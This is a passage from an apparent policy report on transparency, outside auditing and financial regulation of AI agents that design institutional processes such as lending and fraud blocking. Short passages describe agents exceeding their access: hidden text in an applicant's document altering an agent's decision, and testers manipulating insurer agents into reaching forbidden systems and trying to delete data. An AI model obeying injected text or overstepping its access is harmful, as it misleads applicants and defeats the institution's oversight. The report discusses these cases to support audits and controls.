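The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021. It gives public bodies a template for describing how and why they use an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the records online. Few bodies took part while it was voluntary. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records in May 2025. Of these, 53 had been added in the previous 12 months, after the government made the standard mandatory for central departments. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives a later total of 125, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* counts 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each.

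Nobody can turn these totals into a compliance rate. The technology minister, Murray (2026), was asked in Parliament how many AI tools the government was using, and replied in *Government Departments* that there was no single mechanism for counting them all. He added that the standard is a policy rather than a law, and that the government enforces it partly by requiring teams to commit to publishing a record before they receive funding for a tool within its scope.

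The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* says that by December 2025 departments had published records for every tool they had identified as of March that year. That claim excludes the public bodies attached to departments, and it depends on departments identifying their own tools. The campaign group Open Rights Group found no record for two AI tools that the Home Office uses in asylum cases, and says that applicants are not told about them. The Home Office finished rolling them out in July 2025 and April 2026, both after the March 2025 cut-off, so both claims could be true. Published statements can also be poor. In Australia, where statements about AI became mandatory in February 2025, ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reported a year later that many were hard to find or contained little information.

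The UK's mandate to publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard seems to have produced far more of them than voluntary publication did, so registers are worth requiring. But each record describes a tool, so an agent that rewrote a benefits process every month might need only one. The standard also does not cover private banks and insurers, which could publish more useful information about each process.

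*For each process that significantly affects people, the institution publishes the number of cases, the share refused, how many people contested a refusal, how many of them succeeded, and the date and notice of the last change.*

### Objections to telling people more

Most people will probably never read this information. But in *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation study of public attitudes in the UK, participants thought it more important to have the information before or when they encountered an algorithm if more was at stake. They expected less information about uses they saw as low-risk. This favours putting the reason for a refusal in the letter instead of on a website. A published change notice can still be useful with very few readers. For example, a debt adviser who sees 20 clients with short credit histories refused in the same month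 could find out why from a single notice.

Fraudsters might use the notices to evade checks. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions for information that could let people game a process. Before publishing a reason for a decision, an institution should ask whether someone could meet the criterion without becoming a better risk. A longer credit history is hard to fake, although some borrowers pay to be added to a stranger's old account. If a bank disclosed that it blocks large payments made within an hour of a password change, a thief would wait until the hour had passed. The bank should disclose that rule only to its regulator, but it can still tell the customer that it suspected fraud and explain how to release the payment.

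Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Under the ruling, Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Disclosure and trade secrecy conflict less than companies suggest, because the Court does not require companies to hand over a formula. A competitor might work out part of a lender's model from thousands of refusal letters, but each applicant receives only her own.

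The most serious danger is a letter that explains a refusal clearly but gives a false reason. A language model asked to explain the refusal might write that the applicant's income was too low, just because that is a common reason. Guda and colleagues describe how an attack could have the same effect. If text hidden in an applicant's document altered the agent's decision, the lender could send a notice whose reasons didn't match the real basis for the decision, and unknowingly break the accuracy rule.

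Before sending a refusal letter, the lender can check the stated reason by changing that detail in the application and running it again. If the software still refuses the applicant when her income is doubled, low income was probably not the reason. But if two problems would each have caused a refusal, correcting only one leaves the result unchanged. The lender then has to correct both in the same test and mention both in the letter.

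*Reasons in a letter come from the version of the process that decided the case. Software checks that correcting the stated problems would have changed the result, and sends any letter that fails to a person.*

An AI system may still put the reasons into plainer words, but staff should compare a random sample of its letters with the recorded reasons.

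## Having the process audited by outsiders

The lender in the last example wrote its own change notice, chose which tests to describe and counted its own refusals. Applicants have to take those figures on trust, and so does a regulator with 300 lenders to supervise. An independent audit gives them a second opinion. Its value depends on what the auditors can see, who pays them and whether anyone else reads the result.

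### The order of an audit

Suppose auditors examine the lender's loan process a year after it began to give more weight to short credit histories. They would work in this order:

1. *Scope.* The auditors and the lender agree in writing which process, versions and months the audit covers.
2. *Access.* The lender gives the auditors its records, a copy of the process to test and the names of staff to interview.
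3. *Criteria.* The auditors write down what will count as a fault, such as a rule that took effect before the owner approved it.
4. *Sampling.* The auditors draw the cases themselves from a full list. They check that the list is complete by comparing it with another source, such as the number of refusal letters sent.
5. *Testing.* They rerun the sampled cases, trace the rule changes behind them and submit invented applications.
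6. *Findings.* The lender reads a draft and may correct factual mistakes, but it may not negotiate the conclusions.
7. *Publication.* The board and the regulator receive the full report, and the public receives a summary.
8. *Follow-up.* Each fault gets a person responsible for it and a deadline. The auditors then test the repair on new cases.

An audit's result can depend on its scope. In the earlier simulation of lending agents, auditors who examined each agent separately would have passed them all. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *abstraction error*, drawing the wrong conclusion by treating a part as the whole. The paper proposes that auditors of companies building the most capable AI models examine how each company makes safety decisions as well as how its models behave. For a lender, the equivalent is to follow cases from the application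 to the outcome of any complaint.

Auditors set the criteria before testing because, if they already knew the results, they might set the pass mark where the lender passes. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's preferred ones. Otherwise a lender could report its overall error rate and leave out the rate for people with short credit histories.

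### Who can do the auditing

Internal auditors work for the institution but outside the department that runs the process. They know its systems and can start quickly. In the credit deployment described earlier, internal auditors found the outdated identity check that routine monitoring had missed. They count as independent only if they report to the board and not to the head of lending, and even then their employer bears the consequences of whatever they uncover.

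A paid outside auditor has seen how other institutions work and has a reputation to protect, but also wants next year's contract. A regulator's inspectors do not depend on the institution's goodwill and can often demand documents that the institution would prefer to keep private. However, they have many institutions to inspect and may lack technical skill.

Unpaid outside researchers, such as academics, journalists and campaign groups, have no obligations to the institution. But they usually see only what it publishes or what its system produces, and they may risk legal action if they test a system without permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for research done in good faith. An institution could offer some of this protection itself by publishing the terms on which outsiders may submit test cases.

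Internal auditors can check routine changes often, but a process that can seriously harm people needs an outside auditor. Researchers are most useful for noticing what both kinds of auditor have overlooked, which they can do only if the institution publishes enough information.

### What each level of access can detect

Auditors with *black-box* access can only submit inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes several weaknesses of this method. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones might reveal a fault. Even a form with 20 yes-or-no questions has more than a million possible sets of answers. Auditors also cannot test components separately, so a filter that blocks bad outputs may hide a fault in the model behind it. A developer who knows the test cases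 can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two further kinds of access. *White-box* access lets auditors inspect and modify the model, including the numbers it learned in training. *Outside-the-box* access covers the surrounding material, such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Neither replaces the other, because auditors need the model to run tests and the surrounding material to check how the developer chose the training data.

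In an institution's process, the surrounding material also includes the audit records and the people who do the work. The table applies this idea to the lender.

| Access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Two invented applicants who differ only in age get different answers | A fault that affects only an unusual combination of answers; a rule that nobody approved |
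| Records | A rule took effect two days before the owner approved it | Actions that never reached the log; a reviewer who approved files without reading them |
| The model and its instructions | The agent's instructions tell it to keep refusals below a monthly quota | Staff who ignore the output or use it for another purpose |
| Staff interviews | Reviewers have a target of forty files an hour; three people share a password | Faults that staff have not noticed or are afraid to mention |

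Companies have argued for less access than this. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. It is partly persuasive in lending, because differences in results between groups are often the most direct evidence of discrimination, and few auditors could find them by reading code. But testing outputs cannot show who approved a rule or whether reviewers had time to read the files.

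White-box access is also the hardest kind for a bank or university to provide, because it usually rents the model from a vendor. Auditors examining a process will probably learn more from the records, the agent's instructions and private interviews than from the model's internal numbers. A hospital that relies on a vendor's model to recognise disease has more reason to demand to have the model examined too.

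Vendors and institutions can protect their secrets without refusing auditors access. Auditors can work in a secure room, test the model through software that prevents copying, and sign confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers cannot interpret an audit's results properly unless they know what access the auditors had.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper treats level 1 as the best of current practice and recommends level 2, in which auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It concedes that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Several of the researchers work for organisations that test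 or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, but this concession is some evidence that they are not overselling it.

*The auditors receive the audit records, the AI's instructions, a working copy of each version of the process and private interviews with staff they choose. Their report states what access they had and what the institution refused.*

### How many records to examine

The arithmetic behind the earlier 3/*n* rule also shows how many random records auditors should examine. If a process mishandles a share *p* of cases, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires

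(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1%, this gives 298.1, so the auditors need 299 records, or twice as many if they recognise only half of the mishandled cases.

Finding an error is much easier than measuring how often errors occur. Suppose the auditors find one mishandled case among the 299. Their best estimate of the error rate is 0.33%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.85%. The lender handles 10,000 applications a month, so it could be mishandling anywhere from about one to 185 of them. One error in 299 is therefore not enough evidence to call the process either sound or widely defective.

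The auditors would need about 1,500 records to measure an error rate near 1% to within half a percentage point. At 20 minutes a record, that takes about 500 hours, compared with 100 hours for the 299. It makes sense to examine the 299 first, and to examine the larger sample only if an error turns up and its frequency matters.

A random sample may also contain too few people from the group most at risk. About 15% of the lender's applicants have short credit histories, so 299 random records would include about 45 of them. If the process mishandled 1% of this group, the auditors would have only a 36% chance of finding a case. They should draw another 299 records from the group alone. When they estimate the overall rate, they must weight the group at its true share of 15% so that the extra records don't distort the result.

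Auditors should read complaints, which are a quicker way to find faults than random records. However, they cannot use complaints to estimate how common faults are, because people who complain differ from those who don't.

### What happened in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is a rare test of compulsory AI audits, although it concerns hiring. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits report an *impact ratio*, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum.

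For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each, in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said it didn't. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor or hiding the report somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this *null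 compliance*, a state in which outsiders cannot tell an employer that breaks the law from one the law doesn't cover.

Several auditors said in interviews for a companion study that clients had commissioned an audit and then withheld it. Employers have a clear incentive to do this, since the city can fine them up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors believed that many tools on the market would fail that test. One employer had removed a report with low ratios before the study began, though it may have stopped using the tool. These findings are consistent with selective publication, but the study cannot prove it.

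A later and larger collection was less favourable to the tools. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, which contained 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because each audit contains many ratios and counts towards the 53% if even one of them is low.

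The published audits also had serious faults. At least one gave invented applicants random scores, so its results probably showed little about how the tool treats real applicants. Employers could pool their data with other users of the same tool, so a company might post an audit that contained almost none of its own hiring data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left much for auditors to decide, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

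Missing data were an even more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example above did not state their sex. If all were women the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120 and their ratio 0.67. If all were women it advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely, and the share falls to 28% if the missing applicants came from each group in the same proportions as the rest.

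The city did little to make up for these weaknesses. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review of enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department relied on complaints, yet 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

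Local Law 144 shows why an institution such as a bank needs a policy that stops it from deciding privately that a process needs no audit, or from commissioning an audit and keeping an unwelcome result to itself. It does not show that compulsory audits fail in general, because a law with a clearer scope and an active regulator might work much better.

*The institution publishes a list of every process that significantly affects people, with the date of its last independent audit or the reason it has had none. It publishes a summary of every audit, whatever the result, keeps earlier summaries available and sends the full report to its regulator.*

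Lawyers will rightly warn that publishing audit reports gives evidence to people who want to sue. Legislators could reduce this risk by lowering regulatory fines for institutions that publish a fault promptly and repair it. The protection should not extend to claims by people the fault harmed, or the audit would leave them worse off. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the last one. They recommend a central collection of reports, which would stop institutions from quietly replacing old ones.

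### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who reports too many problems may not be hired again. Local Law 144 bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Almost all the employers whose 2023 and 2024 reports Gerchick and colleagues could compare used the same auditor both years. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published report in which it gave a failing result. Employers may have withheld any failures, so this is only weak evidence that the auditor was lenient.

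Environmental audits provide stronger evidence. Wright and colleagues cite research that found that outside auditors, as well as the firms they inspected, reported false air-quality data. In one experiment, economists and the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings repeated. These auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment.

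A regulator or trade association could copy the arrangement by collecting a fee from every lender and assigning auditors from an approved list. A single institution can at least prevent the people whose work is being audited from choosing the auditor.

*The board, or a committee without members who run the process, chooses the auditor and controls the budget. The fee does not depend on the findings, and no auditor examines the same process for more than five years in a row.*

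Rotation slows the work, since each new auditor spends the first weeks learning how the process works. Five years is a compromise, and an institution could rotate auditors sooner for simple processes. Brundage and colleagues add other protections, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between auditing and the companies they audit.

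Auditors also need to be financially liable for poor work. A contract that limits their liability to a small part of the fee gives them little reason to look carefully, but unlimited liability would drive away small firms and encourage the rest to write reports full of qualifications. A reasonable contract would make auditors pay for losses that result from ignoring their own stated method, but not for faults that a careful auditor could have missed.

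An accrediting body can remove incompetent auditors if it checks their work as well as their certificates. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it might also re-examine a few audits each year from the original records, much as the Comptroller did in New York.

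### State laws in Illinois and California

Illinois has gone furthest among US states in requiring AI audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the act's strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, probably only a handful of companies. From 1 January 2028, these developers must have an independent audit every year, publish a redacted summary and send the full report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York State's comparable law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough to qualify.

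TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, as replying that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. New York City's experience supports TechNet's concern, since auditors there filled gaps in the rules in very different ways. Illinois auditors will at least have a written criterion, because they check whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, but it is a weakness that the developer writes that framework.

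California regulates AI auditors under AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law covers anyone who offers or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. They must keep their reports and evidence for ten years. The register should open in 2027, though the article gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

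A companion law, SB 813, creates a voluntary, state-approved class of auditor. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, a court may treat an audit under that law as relevant but not conclusive. AB 1405's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, argued that the state cannot expect industry "to simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires an audit, so a company can still assess itself. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports that SB 1119, signed the day after AB 1405, does require independent child-safety audits for companies that run companion chatbots.

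None of these laws requires a bank, insurer or university to commission an audit of a process that its AI agent designed, so for now most institutions will have to decide for themselves to require one. An audit under SB 315 could cover the company that built the underlying model, but it would examine catastrophic risks such as help with making weapons, not refused loans. AB 1405 could affect whom a Californian insurer may hire to check its compliance with state law.

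### An audit cycle by change tier

Having outside auditors review every change would cost more than most changes are worth. The permission rule for each change is a reasonable guide to how closely they should examine it.

| Permission rule | Routine audit | What the auditors examine |
|---|---|---|
| Notice afterwards | Internal, once a year | A random sample of changes, to see whether any belonged in a stricter tier |
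| Pre-approved plan | Internal every six months; outside every two years | The plan, every change that came close to a limit, and the total change since a person last approved the process |
| Owner's approval | Outside within six months of full use, then once a year | Every approval, 299 random cases and another 299 from each group at risk |

Most processes contain changes of all three kinds, so the next outside audit follows the strictest of the three schedules. A small college could have staff from another college do the audit. Two colleges that audit each other may go easy on each other, so three or more can form a ring in which no college audits its own auditor.

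Even a yearly audit can soon be out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, that the fastest-changing parts of the system should be monitored automatically, and that major changes should prompt extra reviews.

*Each audit report names the version of the process it covers and the conditions on which its conclusions depend. When one of those conditions fails, the institution stops relying on the affected conclusions until an auditor has checked them again.*

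An institution should also order an unscheduled audit if:

- the process has caused serious harm, even if staff have already stopped it;
- the vendor replaces the model, or the agent acquires a new purpose or tool;
- the current version decides more than 5% of a fixed set of past cases differently from the audited one;
- the reviewers' catch rate falls below the owner's limit;
- the share of people who succeed in contesting a refusal doubles;
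- entries are missing from the audit record, or its hashes do not match the outside copy;
- a member of staff or an outside researcher presents evidence of a fault that the owner cannot explain within 30 days.

The 5% and the 30 days are starting points. The owner should not decide whether a trigger applies, because the owner has the most to lose from an audit. Software can report the measurable triggers directly to the board's committee, which can judge the rest. An unscheduled audit only needs to cover the part of the process in doubt, and a check of 299 records takes about 100 hours. If an agent changes the process so often that it triggers these audits every few weeks, the institution should slow its changes until the auditors can keep up.

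## Finance: current rules and a fraud-blocking example

Bank regulators were writing guidance on statistical models long before AI agents existed. In the United States, the main guidance on models now leaves agents out.

### The gap in US bank guidance

Under SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011, US banks were expected to have people outside the development team examine the reasoning behind each model, compare its predictions with what happened and keep monitoring it. On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. The OCC, which supervises national banks, announced the change in the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving".

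The bulletin defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes fixed rules that aren't based on such theories. The guidance therefore doesn't cover an agent that writes fraud rules, and it may not cover the rules the agent writes. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* confirms that the guidance does cover an ordinary machine-learning model that scores payments for risk. A bank could follow SR 26-2 fully by validating the scoring model, without anyone validating the agent that decides which scores lead to a blocked payment.

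Even where the guidance applies, it has little force, because the OCC states that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Statutes and regulations still bind the banks. Federal safety-and-soundness standards call for adequate internal controls, whatever the technology. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes a bank liable, with exceptions, for losses it causes by failing to make a transfer that a consumer properly ordered. Regulation B still applies to credit decisions. According to *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, the guidance adds that banks should use their own risk management to determine the controls for tools outside its scope.

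Commentators in American Banker disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes it for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI by themselves. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* denies that the regulators are stepping back and suggests that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework. Both views can be right, because an examiner may still find a bank's controls over an agent unsafe, even though the bank cannot look up beforehand which controls would be enough.

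In April the regulators promised to issue a request for information "in the near future", asking banks and the public about the use of AI, including agents. It is unclear whether they have done so. The request would collect views and impose no duties.

### When an agent has to ask

The Financial Stability Board's final practices of 15 October 2026 cover AI agents but are voluntary. DIGIT lists 12 practices, four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI throughout its lifetime. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes them as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their risks and the Board will update.

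The practice on human oversight matters most for AI-designed processes. According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, firms should define the specific conditions under which an agent needs human approval, based on the risks of each use. CNA reported that the Board now also considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

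Regulators are placing less emphasis on human review of each decision. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board thought overall accountability mattered more than a human in the loop. The Board's June draft favoured "human-in-command" oversight for agents. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* gave the Board's reason as the difficulty of scaling review to every decision. Triggers for human review are a workable compromise, because people set the limits and also decide the few cases that could do most harm.

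A poorly chosen trigger would miss process changes altogether. The June draft's example was a financial transaction above a certain amount, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). That suits an agent that makes payments. An agent that writes fraud rules moves no money, and each payment its rule stops may be small. Its triggers should count the people affected. For such an agent, a bank could require approval whenever a new rule:

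- stops payments instead of showing a warning;
- would have stopped more than 200 past payments a day;
- would stop payments from any group of customers at more than twice the average rate;
- uses a kind of data that no approved rule uses.

Software outside the agent should enforce these triggers, because a written instruction to seek approval offers little protection if an attacker can manipulate the agent into ignoring its access limits. In a case from the Board's final report, a large life insurer's testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT.

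Many firms will need such triggers soon. Khaleej Times cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of financial-sector respondents reported using agents, though more than half of those were only running pilots.

### The UK and Singapore

On 19 October 2026 the FCA, the UK's financial conduct regulator, published examples of good and poor practice with AI but proposed no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. These include the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

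The examples of poor practice are more useful. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who would govern them, so staff had no clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use of AI, which left gaps in their records. Some assumed that customers would understand the AI's output. One firm did better by testing AI-refined replies to complaints on a sample of consumers before using them.

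The Treasury Committee asked for guidance on what a careful senior manager must do, but the answer remains vague. According to National Law Review's summary, the FCA expects senior managers to take "reasonable steps" to understand and reduce AI risks, which largely restates the existing test.

The Mills Review, which the FCA set up in January 2026 to study AI's longer-term effects on retail finance, considers a spectrum of autonomy, from AI that helps a person with a task to agents that act for customers with little supervision. The spectrum is useful for asking who is in control, but it is a poor measure of risk by itself. An agent that freely moves a customer's savings between their own accounts has more autonomy than one that only drafts fraud rules, yet a bad fraud rule can harm far more people.

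In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines specifically for AI. The draft covers all financial institutions and includes AI agents. Each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Uses with higher ratings would need stricter controls. The draft was issued for consultation, so institutions should work from the current text.

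In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a separate, voluntary framework for AI agents in all sectors. It advises organisations to restrict an agent's tools and permissions beforehand, set checkpoints that require human approval, and monitor the agent while it runs. These runtime controls fill a gap left by an inventory, in which a bank might list its fraud agent once even though the agent goes on to write 50 rules.

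UK and Singaporean regulators expect much the same conduct, but a Singaporean bank can see more easily which documents an inspector will want. The consequences of ignoring guidance also differ. MAS can consider a firm's failure to follow guidelines when assessing the firm's risk, whereas US regulators have ruled out criticising firms for ignoring SR 26-2. In the UK, a firm that repeats the FCA's examples of bad practice may be breaching binding duties, although the examples themselves are not rules.

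### What EU law adds

Annex III of the AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, except for systems used to detect fraud. The only other financial use it lists is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. The Act also relies on existing financial law. Under Article 26(5), a bank that follows its sector's rules on internal governance is treated as meeting the Act's duty to monitor a high-risk system.

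Even if the high-risk duties don't apply to a bank's fraud agent, another EU law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), still does. DORA governs the computer systems of banks, insurers and most other financial firms, and has applied since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve and verify changes to software and systems in a controlled way. This applies whether a person or an AI wrote the change, so a new fraud rule in a live payment system probably counts.

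DORA comes closer than the AI Act to regulating process changes, but it focuses on keeping systems secure and available. A fraud rule that runs as designed but blocks honest customers' payments could comply with it. The firm would usually not have to report the error either. The thresholds for a major incident include 100,000 affected clients, or a tenth of the clients who use the service, and a faulty fraud rule may affect far fewer clients than that.

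Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* suggested that supervisors might use the FSB's practices to judge whether firms meet their existing resilience duties. If they do, firms could find it hard to ignore a voluntary practice such as setting triggers.

### Existing principles or specific rules

Industry mostly wants regulators to rely on existing principles. GFMA, the trade association for large banks, asked the Board for a technology-neutral approach and opposed turning the practices into prescriptive requirements. JPMorganChase said it was "strongly aligned" with the Board's approach. History gives the argument some support, since SR 11-7 consisted of general principles and lasted 15 years, while its replacement singled out particular technologies and immediately left a gap.

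In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stronger financial regulation, broadly accepted the Board's list of risks and welcomed its point that failing to adopt AI can be risky, for example in fraud monitoring. But it judged the list comprehensive only "at the level of the individual institution". This limitation is serious. If ten banks rent the same model and it writes similar rules for all of them, a customer whose payment is blocked by one bank may also be blocked by the other nine, even if each bank's owner has done everything properly.

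The disagreement is about whether a manager can tell from a principle what to do before a launch. The FCA's findings are evidence against the industry's view, because the firms that deployed first and arranged governance later already had the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers Regime to guide them. However, the FCA doesn't say in its published summary how many firms did this, and careless firms might have neglected specific rules too.

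Rules can specify steps without naming a technology. DORA, for example, requires firms to test and approve changes, and this rule will not need rewriting when agents improve. Regulators could extend the approach from system failures to customer harm by requiring firms to estimate how many people a change will wrongly refuse and to have a named person accept that number. Firms would still choose the limits that fit their business.

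### A rule that blocks 1,000 payments a day

A hypothetical UK bank handles 2 million payments a day. Its AI agent, similar to the one in the Financial Stability Board's case study, detects that thieves often add a new payee and send money within minutes. It drafts a rule that blocks any first payment above £200 to a payee the customer added in the previous hour. The rule blocks 0.05% of payments, or 1,000 a day. Of these, 600 are fraudulent and 400 are legitimate, including many deposits from tenants to new landlords.

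In the first scenario, the agent installs the rule on a Friday morning without testing it, and staff discover the problem on Monday. The costs below are based on invented but plausible figures.

| Effect on customers with legitimate payments | After one day | After three days |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked | 400 | 1,200 |
| Money held up, at £450 a payment | £180,000 | £540,000 |
| Time spent getting payments released, at 40 minutes each | 267 hours | 800 hours |
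| Late fees, if one customer in 20 pays £40 | £800 | £2,400 |
| Customers who lose something a refund cannot restore, if one in 200 does | 2 | 6 |

The late fees average £2 a customer, so a bank that looked only at its compensation bill might conclude that the delay costs little. It would overlook six people, some of whom may have lost a flat because their deposit arrived late.

The delay occurred because the bank's screens count each block as fraud prevented, while the complaints go to a call centre in another department. Contacting the first 20 customers whose payments the rule blocked would probably have exposed the fault on Friday. The rule blocks that many payments in about half an hour. The agent had predicted that only 10% of the blocked payments would be legitimate. If that were right, six or more of the 20 would be legitimate only about 1% of the time, compared with 87% of the time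 at the true share of 40%.

If staff then stopped the rule within two hours of launch, it would have blocked about 33 legitimate payments, or somewhat more at a busy time of day. Staff must question customers carefully, because fraudsters often coach their victims to insist that a payment is genuine.

### From owner to audit

The duties from the earlier sections should catch the fault before launch. The head of fraud prevention owns the process, and the bank's statements of responsibilities show which senior manager she reports to. She needs a limit on wrongly blocked payments as well as a target for fraud losses, because an owner judged only on losses would approve almost any rule that stopped more payments. UK rules generally require banks to reimburse victims of payment fraud, so the bank pays for most of the fraud it misses, while customers bear most of the harm from a wrong block.

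On the scoring scale, the rule gets 2 points each for the number of people affected, reversibility and the agent's access, and 1 for novelty. The scorer gives it 3 for severity because a blocked deposit can make someone lose a home, though most customers lose only time or a little money. The rule therefore needs the owner's approval whatever its total.

Testers outside the fraud team run the rule on 30 days of past payments that the old rules allowed. The rule flags 30,000 of them, including 18,000 that customers had reported as fraud. Calls to a sample of the other customers confirm that their payments were legitimate. The testers also find that the agent predicted 10% because it had learned from records that counted every previously blocked payment as fraud.

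Testing the new rule on past payments is better here than a long shadow run, because payments flagged in a shadow run still go through. In a week, these would include 4,200 frauds that the rule could have stopped, worth about £1.9 million at £450 each. The bank therefore limits the shadow run to one day, which is long enough to check that the software works.

The owner refuses the rule. The agent then drafts a version that exempts payees, such as letting agents, who have received money from many of the bank's customers for at least a year. The testers test it on payments from a different month.

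| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Payments blocked a day | 1,000 | 700 |
| Frauds stopped | 600 | 580 |
| Legitimate payments blocked | 400 | 120 |

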